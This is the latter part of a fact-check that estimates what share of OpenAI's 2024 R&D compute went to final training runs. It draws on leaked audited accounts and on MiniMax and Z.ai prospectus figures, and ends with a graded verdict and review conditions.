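Four observations would change the assessment substantially. They can share a review date of December 1, 2027.

| Observation | Who could supply it | Claim it bears on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's R&D compute cost $2.5 billion or less in 2024 | OpenAI, in a share prospectus | Row 4 | Share at least doubles, to 18 percent; below $900 million, the claim reverses |
| GPT-4.5's final run took more than 370 million H100-hours | OpenAI or Microsoft | Rows 5 and 6 | Share rises to at least 17 percent |
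| Training the o-series cost more than $500 million | OpenAI | Row 12 | Share rises to at least 19 percent; above about $2 billion, the claim reverses |
| Synthetic data and unreleased models took more than $1.15 billion | OpenAI or a former employee | The title | The title becomes false; the narrow claim stands |

Outsiders are most likely to see the first one. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reported in June that OpenAI was preparing a confidential filing to sell shares to the public.

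### What OpenAI's leaked accounts add

Better evidence about the totals appeared the same month, when Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron wrote that the Financial Times had independently verified the documents. Garfinkle (2026) and TechSpot cover the same leak, so they don't count as further confirmation. A grade of B2 seems fair, since auditors had checked the accounts but readers see only the lines Zitron copied.

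OpenAI's R&D expenses in 2024 were $7.81 billion. That includes salaries and data, so it is an upper limit on R&D compute, and the $5 billion estimate is well below it. The accounts don't list compute separately for 2024. For 2025 they list R&D expenses of $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks this was most likely for training. If the same 55 percent applied in 2024, R&D compute would have been $4.3 billion, and the final runs would have been about 10 percent of it. The claim would reverse only if compute were less than 12 percent of R&D expenses, which is very unlikely for a company like OpenAI.

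The accounts also put an upper limit on inference spending. OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2024 was $2.65 billion, which may include the $494 million revenue share to Microsoft that The Decoder reports from an earlier leak. Inference therefore probably cost somewhat more than $1.8 billion. The higher figure doesn't affect the narrow claim. The title would also still be true if everything outside the final runs counted as an experiment. Inference would have to exceed $4.5 billion to make it false, and the cost of revenue and all sales and marketing together came to $3.76 billion.

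The accounts show a net loss of $5.09 billion attributable to OpenAI, but this doesn't confirm the loss of about $5 billion implied by the investor documents, because it excludes $3.74 billion of losses assigned to other holders. The operating loss was $8.78 billion, and total costs were $12.48 billion, compared with the $8.7 billion that the projected revenue and loss imply. Employee shares may explain part of the difference, since The Decoder notes that the projected losses for 2026 left them out.

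For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute, half of a $16.3 billion total. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft alone, unless some of that money bought something other than compute. The 2024 total of $6.8 billion in the same document can't be used to check the original analysis, because it equals $3 billion + $2 billion + $1.8 billion and so appears to include Epoch AI's own amortization assumption.

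None of the four conditions had been met by the end of November 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a finding from that month that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold each year, so the 2024 division may be weak evidence of how OpenAI divides its compute now.

### MiniMax and Z.ai: a similar pattern elsewhere

When MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to publish their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. They took the FLOP figures for most of the models from Epoch AI's database and converted FLOP to dollars in a simulation with 50,000 draws. Each draw used the same price and utilization rate for all the models.

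| | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals are much more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from prospectuses, and a company faces legal consequences for a false one. The costs of the final runs are still estimates, and MiniMax's depend heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million, and say it used about 40 percent of MiniMax's training compute. Yet $18 million is 56 percent of the $32 million that their estimate of the final runs' share of spending implies. Without any Hailuo models, that share falls to 12.2 percent. With Hailuo 02 at the top of its range and the other models at their medians, it rises to 48 percent.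 Final runs were therefore likely, but not certainly, a minority of MiniMax's spending.

The reporting periods may also be a problem. Denain and Wu use $141 million for MiniMax's spending in the four quarters to September 2025, but Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for the last three of those quarters alone. For Z.ai, the breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025. Subtracting that from Denain and Wu's total of $216 million leaves only $33 million for the previous half-year, which would make the increase suspiciously sharp. If either total leaves out some spending, the true share is lower than the published one. Z.ai's total also omits hardware that the company owns, which makes the published share too high. A smaller error in the conversion also raises the share. For the one model trained in 8-bit format, Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s,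 although the H800 should reach 1.98 × 10¹⁵ if it matches the H100, as they say it does.

The prospectuses show that at least two other companies also used a low share of their R&D compute for final runs, which makes OpenAI's figure less surprising. But they contain no information about OpenAI, and they would look the same if OpenAI had used 60 percent of its R&D compute for final runs. Denain and Wu therefore go too far when they write that the result shows their OpenAI finding was "not a fluke". The three estimates also share a method, so a mistake in how Epoch AI estimates the cost of final runs could affect all of them.

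Some indirect support comes from the idea that companies behind the frontier can skip experiments others have already done. If they can, final runs should take a smaller share at OpenAI than at those companies. MiniMax's figures fit this, Z.ai's barely do, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Data from a fourth company would help, but the available figures for Anthropic, which include $4.1 billion for training models in 2025, have no matching estimate of its final runs.

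### The verdict

A checker could publish the result like this:

- Claim checked: final training runs of released models took less than half of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024.
- Verdict: very likely correct, at about 95 percent. The best estimate is 9 to 16 percent, compared with Epoch AI's 10 percent.
- Title: "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments" is plausible but not established, because Epoch AI found the amount by subtraction and it includes synthetic data and unreleased models.
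- Weakest inputs: the size of GPT-4.5's cluster, the price OpenAI paid per chip-hour, and utilization during the o-series' reinforcement learning.
- Independence: the reported spending has a single origin, OpenAI's investor documents. Leaked audited accounts are consistent with it but don't list compute separately for 2024.
- Other companies: MiniMax and Z.ai show a similar pattern but don't confirm OpenAI's figures.
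- Checked November 30, 2026. No change condition met. Next review by December 1, 2027, or when OpenAI publishes a prospectus.
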